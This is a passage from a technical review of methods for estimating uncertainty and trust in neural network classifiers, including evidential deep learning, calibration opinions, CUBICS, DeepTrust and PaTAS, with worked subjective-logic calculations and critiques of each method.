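They checked this on an artificial two-class problem where the true probability varied between 0.5 and 0.9. To estimate the correct spread, they trained an ordinary network on 100 different samples of the data. Without a penalty, the second kind of loss produced distributions close to a single point, and the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The first kind gave very different amounts of evidence in 40 runs that differed only in their starting weights. A penalty stabilised both, but no penalty strength they tried brought the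 distributions close to the correct spread.

### Uncertainty that more data doesn't reduce

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) calculate exactly what training with a penalised loss produces. They cover a broad group of methods that use a logarithmic loss and a penalty of strength λ for departing from the flat Dirichlet distribution.

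Let ηₖ be the true probability of class *k* for a given image. With *q* for the network's Dirichlet distribution and E for an average over it, the expected loss for that image is

−Σₖ ηₖ E[ln *p*ₖ] + λ KL(*q* ‖ flat).

This loss equals λ times the divergence between *q* and a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ, plus a constant, so it is lowest when *q* has those parameters. The number of training images doesn't appear in them.

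For a perfectly clear 7 and ten classes, the best possible outputs are:

| Penalty strength λ | Evidence for "7" | Uncertainty | Projected probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

These values are the same whether the network trained on a thousand clear 7s or a billion. Epistemic uncertainty should vanish as such examples accumulate, but here it depends entirely on λ. As λ approaches zero, the evidence becomes infinite, which is the collapse Jürgens and colleagues describe. The calculation also undermines the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because a clear 7 is unambiguous, yet its projected probability is only 0.55 when λ = 0.1.

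The table doesn't apply exactly to the 2018 network. Shen and colleagues show that squared error also leads to a fixed target, though it has no simple formula. Their version of the penalty also covers evidence for every class, whereas the version Gao and colleagues describe leaves out the labelled class and so puts no limit on the evidence for "7" when the image is a clear 7. Uncertainty can then approach zero however few 7s the network has seen.

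The basic problem in each case is that training minimises an average over images. Collecting ten times as many images of the same kind hardly changes that average or the output that minimises it.

Experiments on real images were consistent with the theory. Shen and colleagues trained several evidential networks on training sets of different sizes and measured epistemic uncertainty with mutual information. As the training sets grew, accuracy rose but the uncertainty stayed almost constant. Shen and colleagues also found errors in the proofs of two theorems in an earlier critique by Bengs and colleagues (2022). One of those theorems no longer holds, but the conclusion of the other follows from Shen and colleagues' own result.

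### Why it can still detect unfamiliar inputs

If the uncertainty means so little, something else must explain the good results on unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues point out that these losses raise the total evidence for training images, so a low total can be a sign that an image is unlike them. Energy, the score computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits, works in much the same way.

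When a network computes evidence as the exponential of each logit, its uncertainty and energy scores rank images identically. The uncertainty is *K*/(*K* + Σ exp(*z*ₖ)), which falls whenever the sum rises. For the earlier logits of 5, 3, 2 and seven zeros, the sum is 183 and the uncertainty is 10/193, or 0.05. Any ranking advantage over an ordinary network's energy score must therefore come from the training.

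In tests with CIFAR-10 and four sets of unfamiliar images, Shen and colleagues found that smaller values of λ always improved detection of the unfamiliar images. But a small λ also drives the network's uncertainty about familiar images towards zero, regardless of how much it has learned about them, which makes small values among the least suitable for measuring the network's knowledge.

### Replies to the criticism

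In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) use evidential learning to predict which search results people click on. They prove that their objective, too, is highest when the distributions shrink to single points. They nevertheless cite Meinert and colleagues' argument that practitioners should treat evidential uncertainty as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement.

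This defence is reasonable for ranking. Someone who sets a cutoff on labelled images needs only a score that tends to be higher for worse answers, and Jürgens and colleagues agree that many applications use nothing more. But it gives up the main attraction of an opinion, because an uncertainty of 0.25 no longer means the network has as much evidence as nine observations would provide.

Shen and colleagues propose restoring that meaning by measuring how predictions vary between models. They train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the training data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The target is now a measured distribution, which can narrow as data accumulate. In their experiments, uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should. The method was among the best for both OOD detection and misclassification detection,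 with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100. New images still need only one forward pass, but training takes as much computation as training an ensemble, and the method has an ensemble's weaknesses, including errors that all its members share.

A third group of researchers has worked on the low accuracy of many evidential networks. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) traces it to images for which the network outputs no evidence. If every input to the final ReLU is negative, all the outputs are zero, and a small change in the weights leaves them at zero. The image then has no effect on training, even though it is labelled.

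In a demonstration with only four MNIST images, an evidential network learned two of them. Its evidence for the other two fell to about zero and stayed there, so its accuracy was still 50% after 100 steps. An ordinary softmax network soon got all four right. The penalty on unsupported evidence can make the problem worse, because it pushes the evidence for difficult images towards zero, where the network can't learn from them.

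Their solution, GRED, adds a term that raises the labelled class's output whenever that output is negative before the final function. Its strength equals the uncertainty, so it is strongest when there is no evidence and fades as evidence builds up. These are some of their results on CIFAR-100:

| Evidence function | Accuracy | Accuracy on the most confident 20% | Accuracy on the most confident 50% |
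|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 55.5% | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Exponential | 75.8% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Exponential with GRED | 76.0% | 99.4% | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the ReLU with an exponential. The added term raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between runs, and slightly lowered accuracy on the most confident half.

The term makes a much bigger difference when the penalty is strong. With the penalty's weight at 1, accuracy was only 34.3% without GRED, compared with about 70% with it. Calibration error, however, was lower without GRED, at 1.6% compared with 26.4%. The network without GRED gave nearly uniform predictions for many images, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The network with GRED was badly underconfident.

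Leaving out the penalty isn't a good alternative. When Pandey and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images to cause errors, uncertainty stayed low in the network trained without a penalty, even as the attacks grew stronger. A stronger penalty raised the uncertainty but reduced accuracy. Their work doesn't resolve the dispute over what evidential uncertainty means, which they describe as separate. GRED lets the network learn from more of its training images, but the network's uncertainty still depends on the loss and the penalty.

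### Opinions from a network's record

An opinion has a clearer meaning when its evidence consists of observed outcomes. In *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2024) run a trained network on labelled images and group its softmax outputs for each class into ten clusters, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. They need no access to the network's internals.

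Ouattara and colleagues measure a network's calibration by comparing the number of right answers expected from its stated probabilities with the actual number. Suppose the output for "7" falls between 0.9 and 1 for 1,000 images. They take the middle of that range, 0.95, as the stated probability, so they expect 950 of the images to be 7s. If only 900 are, the positive evidence is 900 and the negative evidence is the shortfall of 50. With *W* = 2, the opinion is (0.945, 0.053, 0.002). If they counted wrong answers instead, the negative evidence would be 100.

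The difference is larger at low probabilities. If the output for "7" is close to 0.05 for 1,000 images and 50 of them are 7s, the network is perfectly calibrated. The positive evidence is 50, the negative evidence is zero, and the belief is 0.96. Belief here refers to the accuracy of the stated probability, not to the chance that an image is a 7, which is only 5%.

Ouattara and colleagues then add up the evidence from all the clusters to get an opinion about each class. On MNIST, after temperature scaling, trust stayed at about 0.65 and distrust at about 0.35 throughout training. This much distrust is surprising for a network that classifies digits well, but the choice of cluster midpoints can explain nearly all of it.

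A hypothetical perfect network gives "7" a probability of 1 for 1,000 images of 7s and 0 for 9,000 images of other digits. The top cluster contains 1,000 images of 7s, but the method predicts 950, so the difference adds 50 units of negative evidence. The bottom cluster contains none, but the method predicts 450 (5% of 9,000), which adds another 450. With 1,000 units of positive evidence and 500 of negative, the network gets a trust of 0.67 and a distrust of 0.33. Using the average output in each cluster, an option the paper also mentions, would reduce the negative evidence to zero.

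The method did respond to overconfidence on CIFAR-10. After 20 passes through the training data, when the network had begun to overfit, trust was about 0.48 and distrust about 0.58 without temperature scaling, compared with about 0.70 and 0.40 with it. These values are only approximate, since trust, distrust and uncertainty add up to more than one in both cases.

All these opinions describe the network as a whole. To score individual answers, Ouattara and colleagues suggest keeping a separate opinion for each cluster. When the network classifies a new image, a system would look up the clusters that the network's outputs fall into and combine their opinions. Ouattara and colleagues outline this extension but don't test it.

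### Counting evidence by situation

Clusters can also depend on the conditions in which a network is working. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate count for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They tested this on a network that finds people, cars and other objects in photographs taken from vehicles. For people, each person in a photograph counts as a success if the network found them and a failure if it didn't:

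| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The overall figure has almost no uncertainty, but it is a very poor predictor of how well the network performs in fog. If the outcomes were independent, a network that finds 65% of people would find five or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 attempts. But some of the 22 people may have been in the same photograph, which would make the evidence weaker than 22 independent outcomes.

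When evidence is scarce, the base rate becomes important. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the projected probability for fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but hardly changes the one for clear days. In the most extreme case, the test set contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The success rate is 0%, but the opinion is (0, 1/3, 2/3), with a projected probability of 1/3. This probability is a more sensible summary of one observation than 0%, although it depends more on the base rate than on the observation.

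The system also has to identify which situation it is in. If its confidence in the likelier of two situations is 80%, CUBICS counts 0.8 of an outcome towards that situation and 0.2 towards the other. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of putting evidence from clear days in the wrong category. They conclude that this mainly makes situations harder to distinguish and doesn't create false precision.

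Their own formulas suggest a more serious problem for rare situations. Moving 1% of the clear-day outcomes into the fog category would add about 28 people found and 15 missed. The projected probability for fog would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, making the estimate much less accurate, yet the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

These opinions also describe how well the network finds people, not how reliable a particular detection is. If the network misses someone, there is no answer to score, and its low success rate in fog doesn't show whether a detection it does make there is correct. To score a detection, the opinions would have to be based on counts of true detections and false alarms.

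### When a cluster stands in for one answer

Using a cluster's record to score a new answer assumes that the new answer is like the earlier ones. This assumption can fail with Grother's classifier, which had error rates of 1.7% on the Census employees' digits and 6.8% on the students'. If one cluster held 1,000 digits from each group, it would have 85 errors in 2,000 answers. The opinion would have a disbelief of 0.042 and an uncertainty of only 0.001, but the combined error rate would be too high for the employees and too low for the students. The low uncertainty means only that the average is well established, and that average may not apply to a particular writer.

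Clusters based on softmax outputs also discard differences between images with similar outputs. If a plain 7 and a boot both get 0.95 for "7", they fall into the same cluster and receive the same opinion. Even among familiar images, an output of 0.91 gets the same score as one of 0.99, so the opinions can rank answers less finely than MSP does. The opinions can improve calibration, as temperature scaling can, but they add no information about the individual image.

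Smaller clusters group answers that are more alike but leave less evidence in each cluster. Spreading 10,000 labelled answers evenly over ten clusters gives each cluster an uncertainty of 0.002. Dividing each cluster evenly among 100 situations leaves ten answers in each situation and raises the uncertainty to 0.17. A cluster so narrow that it contained only the new answer would have no past outcomes, so its opinion would be vacuous.

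## Carrying trust opinions through the network

Opinions based on past outcomes treat a network as a closed box. Another approach follows the network's calculations. It starts with opinions about the training data and the new input, attaches an opinion to every weight, and combines these opinions in the same order as the network combines numbers. DeepTrust, published in July 2020, was an early method of this kind. A later one, PaTAS (Parallel Trust Assessment System), appeared in November 2025 and changed substantially in a 2026 revision.

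### Trust through a single neuron

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. To carry trust through a neuron, a method needs a replacement for each operation. Subjective logic offers discounting in place of multiplication and fusion in place of addition. Both were designed for recommendations between people. If Alice only partly trusts Bob, discounting weakens any opinion he gives her. Fusion combines several people's opinions into one.

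The classic discounting rule, as Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, set it out, multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief by Alice's belief in Bob. Everything left over becomes uncertainty. With (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) for Alice's opinion of Bob and (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂) for Bob's opinion, the result is

(*b*₁*b*₂, *b*₁*d*₂, 1 − *b*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*d*₂).

In a neuron, the opinion about the weight replaces the opinion about Bob. Suppose the opinion about a weight is (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the opinion about its input is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Discounting gives a belief of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, a disbelief of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.24.

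Now suppose another input, after discounting, contributes (0.5, 0, 0.5). Averaging fusion multiplies each belief by the other opinion's uncertainty, so the more certain opinion has more influence:

*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂), *u* = 2*u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂).

Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. Here the belief is (0.72 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24)/0.74, and the neuron's opinion is about (0.65, 0.03, 0.32).

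The formula is easier to understand in terms of evidence. With a prior weight of 2, (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) stands for 6 observations in favour and a third of an observation against, while (0.5, 0, 0.5) stands for 2 in favour and none against. Averaging fusion takes the mean of these counts, which is 4 in favour and a sixth against. Cumulative fusion adds them and gives a more confident opinion, (0.77, 0.03, 0.19).

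Whether to average opinions or add their evidence depends on whether the sources are independent. Ouattara and colleagues, who developed PaTAS, give the example of two thermometers in a room. If both are of the same type, their errors are probably correlated and averaging is safer. If they work in different ways, adding their evidence is reasonable.

### How DeepTrust forms an opinion

In DeepTrust, Cheng and colleagues replace addition with averaging fusion, and multiplication with binomial multiplication rather than discounting. Binomial multiplication is the subjective-logic version of "and", so it gives an opinion on whether both the input and the weight are good. For the two opinions in the example, with base rates of 0.5, it gives (0.79, 0.05, 0.16). Distrust in a weight becomes distrust in the result under binomial multiplication, whereas discounting turns it into uncertainty about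 the result.

The method works as follows:

1. Someone assigns an opinion to each training example. One opinion covers both the features and the label, because it is often unclear which of them is damaged.
2. Every weight and constant starts with a vacuous opinion.
3. Each neuron gets a forward opinion. DeepTrust multiplies the opinion about each input by the opinion about its weight, then fuses the results with the opinion about the neuron's constant. Activation functions such as ReLU have no counterpart.
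4. Each output neuron also gets a backward opinion. During training, DeepTrust counts an output as positive evidence if it is within a small tolerance of the correct value and as negative evidence if it is not. It turns the counts into an opinion and multiplies that by the opinion about the label. The result also updates the opinions about the weights.
5. DeepTrust fuses the forward and backward opinions of each output neuron, then fuses all the output neurons into one opinion about the network.

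Hidden neurons are left out of the last step because their opinions have already passed into the output neurons and would otherwise count twice.

These steps rate the network as a whole. To rate an answer from a finished network, DeepTrust first uses labelled validation data to form an opinion about the network, then carries the opinion about the new input forward through the network.

### Similar accuracy, different trust

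Cheng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, one with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and the other with two hidden layers of 500 units each. They trained each network on every image only once, which explains the modest accuracy. In some runs, they randomly changed a share of the labels and gave those examples vacuous opinions.

| Damaged labels | One layer: accuracy | One layer: trust | Two layers: accuracy | Two layers: trust |
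|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.29% | 78.46% | 91.03% | 67.54% |
| 10% | 81.18% | 60.74% | 80.74% | 44.71% |
| 20% | 71.77% | 50.00% | 73.53% | 30.34% |
| 30% | 67.90% | 50.00% | 65.22% | 25.09% |
| 50% | 52.60% | 49.99% | 53.15% | 25.10% |
| 100% | 36.10% | 49.99% | 37.19% | 25.10% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a well-designed network keeps more trust even with bad data, and they suggest using trust to choose between networks with similar accuracy. The table gives little support for that advice. The damage affected the two networks' accuracy about equally, so the large gap in trust doesn't match any difference in their answers. Trust also stops falling at 20% damage for one network and 30% for the other, while accuracy keeps falling, by nearly half.

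The plateaus, close to one half for one hidden layer and one quarter for two, seem to reflect the formulas more than the networks. Depth alone can lower trust when a method multiplies opinions at each layer. If every layer passed on 90% of the belief it received, 73% would remain after three layers and 35% after ten. In one of their analyses of PaTAS, Ouattara and colleagues adjust for this by taking the *L*th root of belief plus disbelief for a network with *L* layers, which would return 0.9 in both cases.

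Another experiment gave the DeepTrust paper its title, *There Is Hope After All*. Cheng and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute a logical "or" and varied only the opinion about its training data. A vacuous opinion led to higher trust than an opinion of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or (0.5, 0.5, 0). They therefore recommend a vacuous opinion when there is little information about the data. This creates an awkward incentive not to check a dataset, since someone who finds as much bad as good in it gets a lower score than someone who never checks.

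### Opinions that somebody has to supply

DeepTrust's users have to judge for themselves how reliable the data are, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that data collectors rarely provide such a judgement. In the experiment with damaged labels, the researchers knew which labels they had changed.

*Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and a new colleague, calls this one of DeepTrust's biggest limitations. It also extends the approach to convolutional networks, which DeepTrust does not directly cover. These networks often use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of features. The extended method passes on the opinion attached to that value. The paper then proposes a form of pooling that keeps the most trusted value instead of the largest, so trust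 affects the network's answers as well as their scores.

A more serious limit for scoring single answers is that DeepTrust's calculation never uses the pixel values. If a clear 7, a smudged 7 and a picture of a boot all come with the same opinion, DeepTrust cannot tell them apart by their content. In a typical test of misclassification detection, nobody has rated the test images individually, so the score could not rank them by what they show. Cheng and colleagues present leaving out the pixel values as an advantage, because the method then works for predicting numbers as well as classes.

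### The 2016 election example

Cheng and colleagues also applied DeepTrust to predictions of the 2016 US presidential election. They trained a small network on more than 7,000 state polls, with the state as its only input. It predicted that Hillary Clinton would win 38 states and 426 electoral votes, and DeepTrust gave this prediction a trust of 0.21. Cheng and colleagues then added inputs such as sample size, education and household income, and trained a larger network. It predicted a victory for Donald Trump, with a trust of 0.50. They suggest that DeepTrust could have been used to warn about the forecasts of a Clinton victory.

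It could not have done so in this form, because the validation data was the actual election result, with an opinion of full belief. The first network's predictions disagreed with the result more often, so it collected more negative evidence. Its trust after validation was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the network that picked the winner. The comparison therefore mostly reflects which network turned out to be right. A fair test would have validated both networks on earlier elections and scored their 2016 predictions before the outcome was known.

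### PaTAS gives each neuron a trust node

PaTAS runs a network of trust nodes alongside the neural network, with one node for each neuron. Each trust node receives opinions instead of numbers. It discounts the opinion about each input by the opinion about the corresponding weight, then fuses the results.

PaTAS discounts less than the classic rule because it multiplies by the projected probability of the weight's opinion instead of its belief alone. For the weight in the example, this probability is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The discounted opinion becomes (0.81, 0.045, 0.145) instead of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), and averaging it with (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives about (0.74, 0.03, 0.22).

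The opinions about the weights come from training. A weight's gradient measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and training uses the gradients to decide how far to move each one. After every batch of training examples, PaTAS does the following:

1. It combines the supplied opinions about the labels in the batch.
2. For each neuron, it counts how many incoming weights have a gradient smaller than a threshold ε. These count as positive evidence and the rest as negative. A hidden unit with 700 small gradients and 84 large ones gets the opinion (0.891, 0.107, 0.003).
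3. It adjusts this opinion for trust in the labels. With fully trusted labels the opinion stays as it is, and with less trust in them it moves towards the vacuous opinion.
4. It fuses the adjusted opinion with the existing opinion about each of the neuron's incoming weights.
5. It multiplies the result by a cautious combination of the opinions about the input and the labels, which takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief of the two.

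The idea behind the count is that a weight has settled if trusted data no longer push it to change.

### Following the path of one image

PaTAS can also give different scores to two images with identical pixel opinions, such as full trust in every pixel, if the images activate different hidden units. When the network classifies an image, PaTAS records which hidden units were active and builds a temporary trust network from the matching nodes. Alternatively, it can keep every node and give more influence to those with stronger activations. It then passes the pixel opinions through the trust network and can use the output opinion for the predicted class as the trust in the answer.

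In an experiment from the paper's first version, when PaTAS treated all pixels as trusted, adding the attacker's patch to an image lowered its trust only slightly, from 0.484 to 0.449. Marking the patch pixels as distrusted changed the opinion to (0.35, 0.1, 0.55). Information about which pixels were bad had a much larger effect than the path through the network.

The revised version can form pixel opinions without human judgement. For each pixel, PaTAS calculates the average and standard deviation of its brightness in the training images. If a new pixel is within one standard deviation of the average, it gets 50 units of positive evidence. Beyond that, the positive share falls quickly. It is exp(−2), or 14%, at three standard deviations, where the opinion about a typical pixel is (0.13, 0.83, 0.04). Pixels that hardly vary in the training images can count up to 64 times as much as a typical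 pixel.

An image of a boot has bright pixels in places where digits are almost always black, so this method would assign it low trust. The method suits centred images like those in MNIST. In photographs of traffic signs, every pixel varies a lot, and Ouattara and colleagues found the resulting opinions uninformative.

### The poisoned sixes

In the poisoning test, Ouattara and colleagues had swapped the labels of some 6s and 9s and added a patch to the images. Their results for several patch sizes show what the trust values respond to:

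| Patch, in pixels | Trust in label 3 | Trust in label 6 | Accuracy on patched 3s | Accuracy on patched 6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.897 | 0.577 | 78.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.895 | 0.576 | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.881 | 0.570 | 22.1% | 0.8% |
| 27 × 27 | 0.697 | 0.490 | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the two labels is as large with one patched pixel as with 16, so it must come almost entirely from the distrust supplied for the 6 labels. Trust in the label 3 hardly changes across the first three rows, although the network's accuracy on patched 3s drops from 78% to 22%. Someone relying on trust in the label alone would get no warning about those images.

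The network classified 98.0% of clean 3s and 97.6% of clean 6s correctly, but PaTAS gave them trust values of 0.884 and 0.503. These values would be misleading as predictions of error. A system with a cutoff of 0.7 would reject the 6s as a group, although nearly all of those answers would be right. The low value for the 6s is justified as a warning about the training data, because the same network misreads almost every 6 that has a patch.

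### The training audit

Ouattara and colleagues also used PaTAS to audit training. They corrupted different shares of the training labels and compared trust in the resulting networks with trust in a network trained on clean labels. Trust was 31.7% lower at every level of corruption they tested. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, trust was 0.697 for a convolutional network trained on clean labels and 0.521 for one trained on noisy labels, a drop of 25%.

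The audit needs no test data, which is an advantage when every available label may be bad. But the drop is the same size at every severity level, so it can reveal a problem but not how severe it is. Average softmax confidence did track severity, though Ouattara and colleagues point out that measuring this confidence requires clean held-out images.

The drops are equal, although gradients should respond more to many wrong labels than to a few. A change in the label opinions that PaTAS takes as input would explain equal drops more easily, but the alarm would then depend on someone already doubting the labels.

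Results on breast-tumour records in the paper's first version show how much the supplied opinions affect the final trust. Ouattara and colleagues ran PaTAS twice on equally degraded data, with the same accuracy on the training and test sets. The final trust was 0.31 with a vacuous opinion about the data and 0.17 with an opinion of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

### What the theorems establish

Proofs for PaTAS show how opinions on the pixels affect the opinion on the answer. If the opinion on every pixel is vacuous, so is the opinion on the answer, however good the network is. Swapping belief and disbelief in all the pixel opinions also swaps them in the opinion on the answer. If every pixel is fully trusted, disbelief in the answer is zero.

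These are sensible checks on the arithmetic, but none of them links trust to correct answers. Jiang and colleagues' theorem does connect the nearest-neighbour trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, though under strong assumptions.

The result about fully trusted pixels also weakens one of the main reasons to use subjective logic. Ouattara and colleagues want to separate distrust, caused for instance by poisoned labels, from uncertainty caused by noise. But if an image's pixels are fully trusted, distrust in the training labels can only appear in the answer as uncertainty. An answer with a trust of 0.503 would then have an uncertainty of 0.497 and a distrust of zero, even though PaTAS had been given explicit information that labels were wrong.

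Another theorem covers repeated updates to the weights. Suppose a weight starts with a vacuous opinion and each batch supplies the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), which stands for 8 positive observations. Averaging fusion takes the mean of the old and new evidence each time, so the weight's evidence goes from 0 to 4, 6, 7 and so on towards 8. The opinion converges, as the theorem states. But the influence of earlier batches roughly halves with every update, so even after thousands of batches the weight has no more evidence than a single batch supplies. Its uncertainty therefore never drops below that of a single batch, although uncertainty in subjective logic is supposed to shrink as evidence accumulates.

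Ouattara and colleagues chose averaging because adding the evidence would eventually remove all uncertainty. In their MNIST test, the final trust was almost the same with averaging (0.988) as with adding (0.990).

### Do the operations fit together?

Ouattara and colleagues criticise DeepTrust's combination of fusion and multiplication for lacking "algebraic consistency". They add that Cheng and colleagues specify the backward step for only a single layer, so it is unclear how it should work in deeper networks. In DeepTrust, only output neurons have backward opinions, which confirms the second criticism.

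The first complaint also partly applies to PaTAS, which replaces multiplication with discounting when opinions move forward but still uses binomial multiplication to update the weights. If the combined opinion about inputs and labels has a disbelief of 0.05, multiplication alone would raise a weight's disbelief to 0.51 after 14 batches and eventually to 1. The fusion step counteracts this increase, and the values were stable in experiments. But the convergence proof covers only fusion, and Ouattara and colleagues leave open whether the two steps together must converge.

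The theory in the paper's first version was even weaker, because its convergence theorems assumed that opinions form a group, a structure in which every operation can be undone. Fusion can't generally be undone, because that would require negative amounts of evidence. The revised proofs drop this assumption.

### Problems with discounting

Discounting has problems that were known long before PaTAS. Škorić and colleagues point out that fusion adds up evidence while discounting multiplies probabilities, and that the two don't work well together.

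One consequence is that discounting destroys more evidence than one would expect. The input opinion (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) stands for 36 observations in favour and 2 against. After classic discounting by a weight with a belief of 0.8, only 6 and a third remain, a loss of five-sixths. PaTAS's version keeps about 11 of the 36 favourable observations. More evidence about the input hardly helps. Even with a million favourable observations, no more than 8 would survive the classic rule, which is the amount of evidence behind the weight. (Škorić and colleagues put this limit at a quarter of the weight's evidence, but their own conversion formula gives the full amount.)

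Discounting opinions before combining them also gives a different result from combining them first, though it shouldn't. Škorić and colleagues imagine that Bob tests chocolate's medicinal value on two days and reports to Alice, whose opinion of him is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). His two findings are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If Alice discounts each finding and then combines them by adding their evidence, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If she combines the findings before discounting, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449).

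Averaging fusion, which DeepTrust and PaTAS use, doesn't solve this. The same opinions then give (0.23, 0.25, 0.51) or (0.21, 0.30, 0.49). In a neural network, multiplying two inputs by the same number and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and then multiplying, but the trust opinion can differ between the two.

Averaging does help with double counting. In the small MNIST network, each pixel feeds 128 hidden units, all of which feed every output, so the same evidence reaches each output 128 times. If each copy were (0.5, 0, 0.5), adding them would give 256 observations and a belief of 0.99, while averaging would leave the opinion at (0.5, 0, 0.5).

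Škorić and colleagues propose a different rule, in which discounting multiplies the amount of evidence by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.8, the 36 and 2 observations become 28.8 and 1.6, and the opinion is (0.89, 0.05, 0.06). Under this rule, discounting and fusion give the same result in either order.

This rule can't simply replace the one in PaTAS. It excludes opinions with no uncertainty, because they stand for infinite evidence, which stays infinite even when scaled down to 80%. PaTAS uses such an opinion, (1, 0, 0), for trusted data. Under the new rule, a fully trusted input would produce a fully trusted answer unless the weights had no trust at all. Ouattara and colleagues would first have to choose a finite amount of evidence for trusted data.

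### Are large gradients a reason for distrust?

A small gradient can mean that a weight has settled on a good value, but it can also mean that the weight's input is small, because the gradient is the neuron's error signal multiplied by that input. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images are almost always black, with a value of zero, so the gradients of their weights are almost always zero too. PaTAS counts these zero gradients as evidence of trust, although training has hardly moved the weights from their random starting values.

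Gradients also shrink when a network has learned something false, as the breast-tumour network did in the test with replaced labels, so small gradients can't reveal this kind of failure. Trust fell to zero in that test because Ouattara and colleagues had marked the labels as distrusted.

The size of a gradient also depends on arbitrary choices. Multiplying the loss by ten and dividing the step size by ten leaves the updates in ordinary gradient descent unchanged but makes every gradient ten times as large. More gradients would then exceed a fixed threshold, which would lower trust in an identical network.

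The choice of threshold changed the trust scores in the experiments. On the breast-tumour records, with fully trusted data, PaTAS gave a trust of 0.79 with a threshold of 0.01 and 0.90 with a threshold of 0.1. On MNIST, trust was 0.573 with a threshold of 0.001, 0.976 with 0.01 and 0.989 for every tested value from 0.05 to 1.

Ouattara and colleagues treat the long flat stretch as a sign of robustness. A less favourable explanation is that nearly all the gradients are below 0.05, so the count no longer depends on them. If all 784 gradients of a hidden unit count as small, its weights get a belief of 784/786, or 0.997. For an output unit with 128 incoming weights, the belief is 128/130, or 0.985. Passing a fully trusted image through weights like these gives a trust of about 0.99, close to the reported value, without any information about what the network has learned.

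The same count would explain why wider networks get higher trust scores. With vacuous opinions about the training data and a threshold of 0.05, trust rose about 10%, from 0.306 with 16 hidden units to 0.337 with 128. If all gradients are small, the belief in the output weights rises about 11%, from 16/18 to 128/130.

### Weights of any size count equally

PaTAS tracks how much to trust each weight but doesn't account for how large the weight is. Ouattara and colleagues introduce PaTAS with a formula that predicts rent as 10 times a flat's size plus 100 times its number of rooms. If both weights are fully trusted, the opinion about the rent is the fusion of the opinions about size and rooms, calculated without the numbers 10 and 100.

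Suppose the size has an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the number of rooms has (0, 0.9, 0.1). Averaging gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) for the rent. The average would be the same even if the weight for rooms were 0.001, although a wrong room count would then barely change the prediction. An image classifier has many weights close to zero, so distrust in pixels that barely affect an answer can lower trust in that answer as much as distrust in the pixels that decide it.

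Giving more influence to strongly active units only partly fixes this. A hidden unit with a high activation but a tiny weight to the predicted class still contributes a lot to the trust, though it contributes almost nothing to the answer. Multiplying each activation by its weight would better measure the unit's contribution to the answer.

### What it costs to run

PaTAS has to store an opinion for every weight. An opinion's three parts sum to one, so if the base rate is fixed, each opinion adds two numbers, which triples the memory for the parameters. The MNIST network with 128 hidden units has about 102,000 weights and constants and would need about 204,000 more numbers. ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, would need about 50 million.

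Training also takes longer, since PaTAS updates each of these opinions after every batch. Each new image requires a pass through the trust nodes as well as the ordinary forward pass. For each connection, the trust pass uses several operations where the ordinary pass uses one multiplication and one addition. The result for one image can't be reused for the next if the two images activate different units.

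Unlike an ensemble, PaTAS needs only one trained network. But it uses the gradients computed during training, so someone who downloads a finished network can't apply it as described without the training data and another round of training. DeepTrust is easier to add after training, because it can compute its opinion of the network from labelled validation examples.

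## The families measured side by side

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because networks make different errors, and some errors are easier to detect than others. In the revised PaTAS paper, Ouattara and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates, distance-based detectors and subjective-logic methods on the same data, using networks of the same design. The networks were small. The researchers were testing their own method, but they report where it does worse.

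### How the test worked

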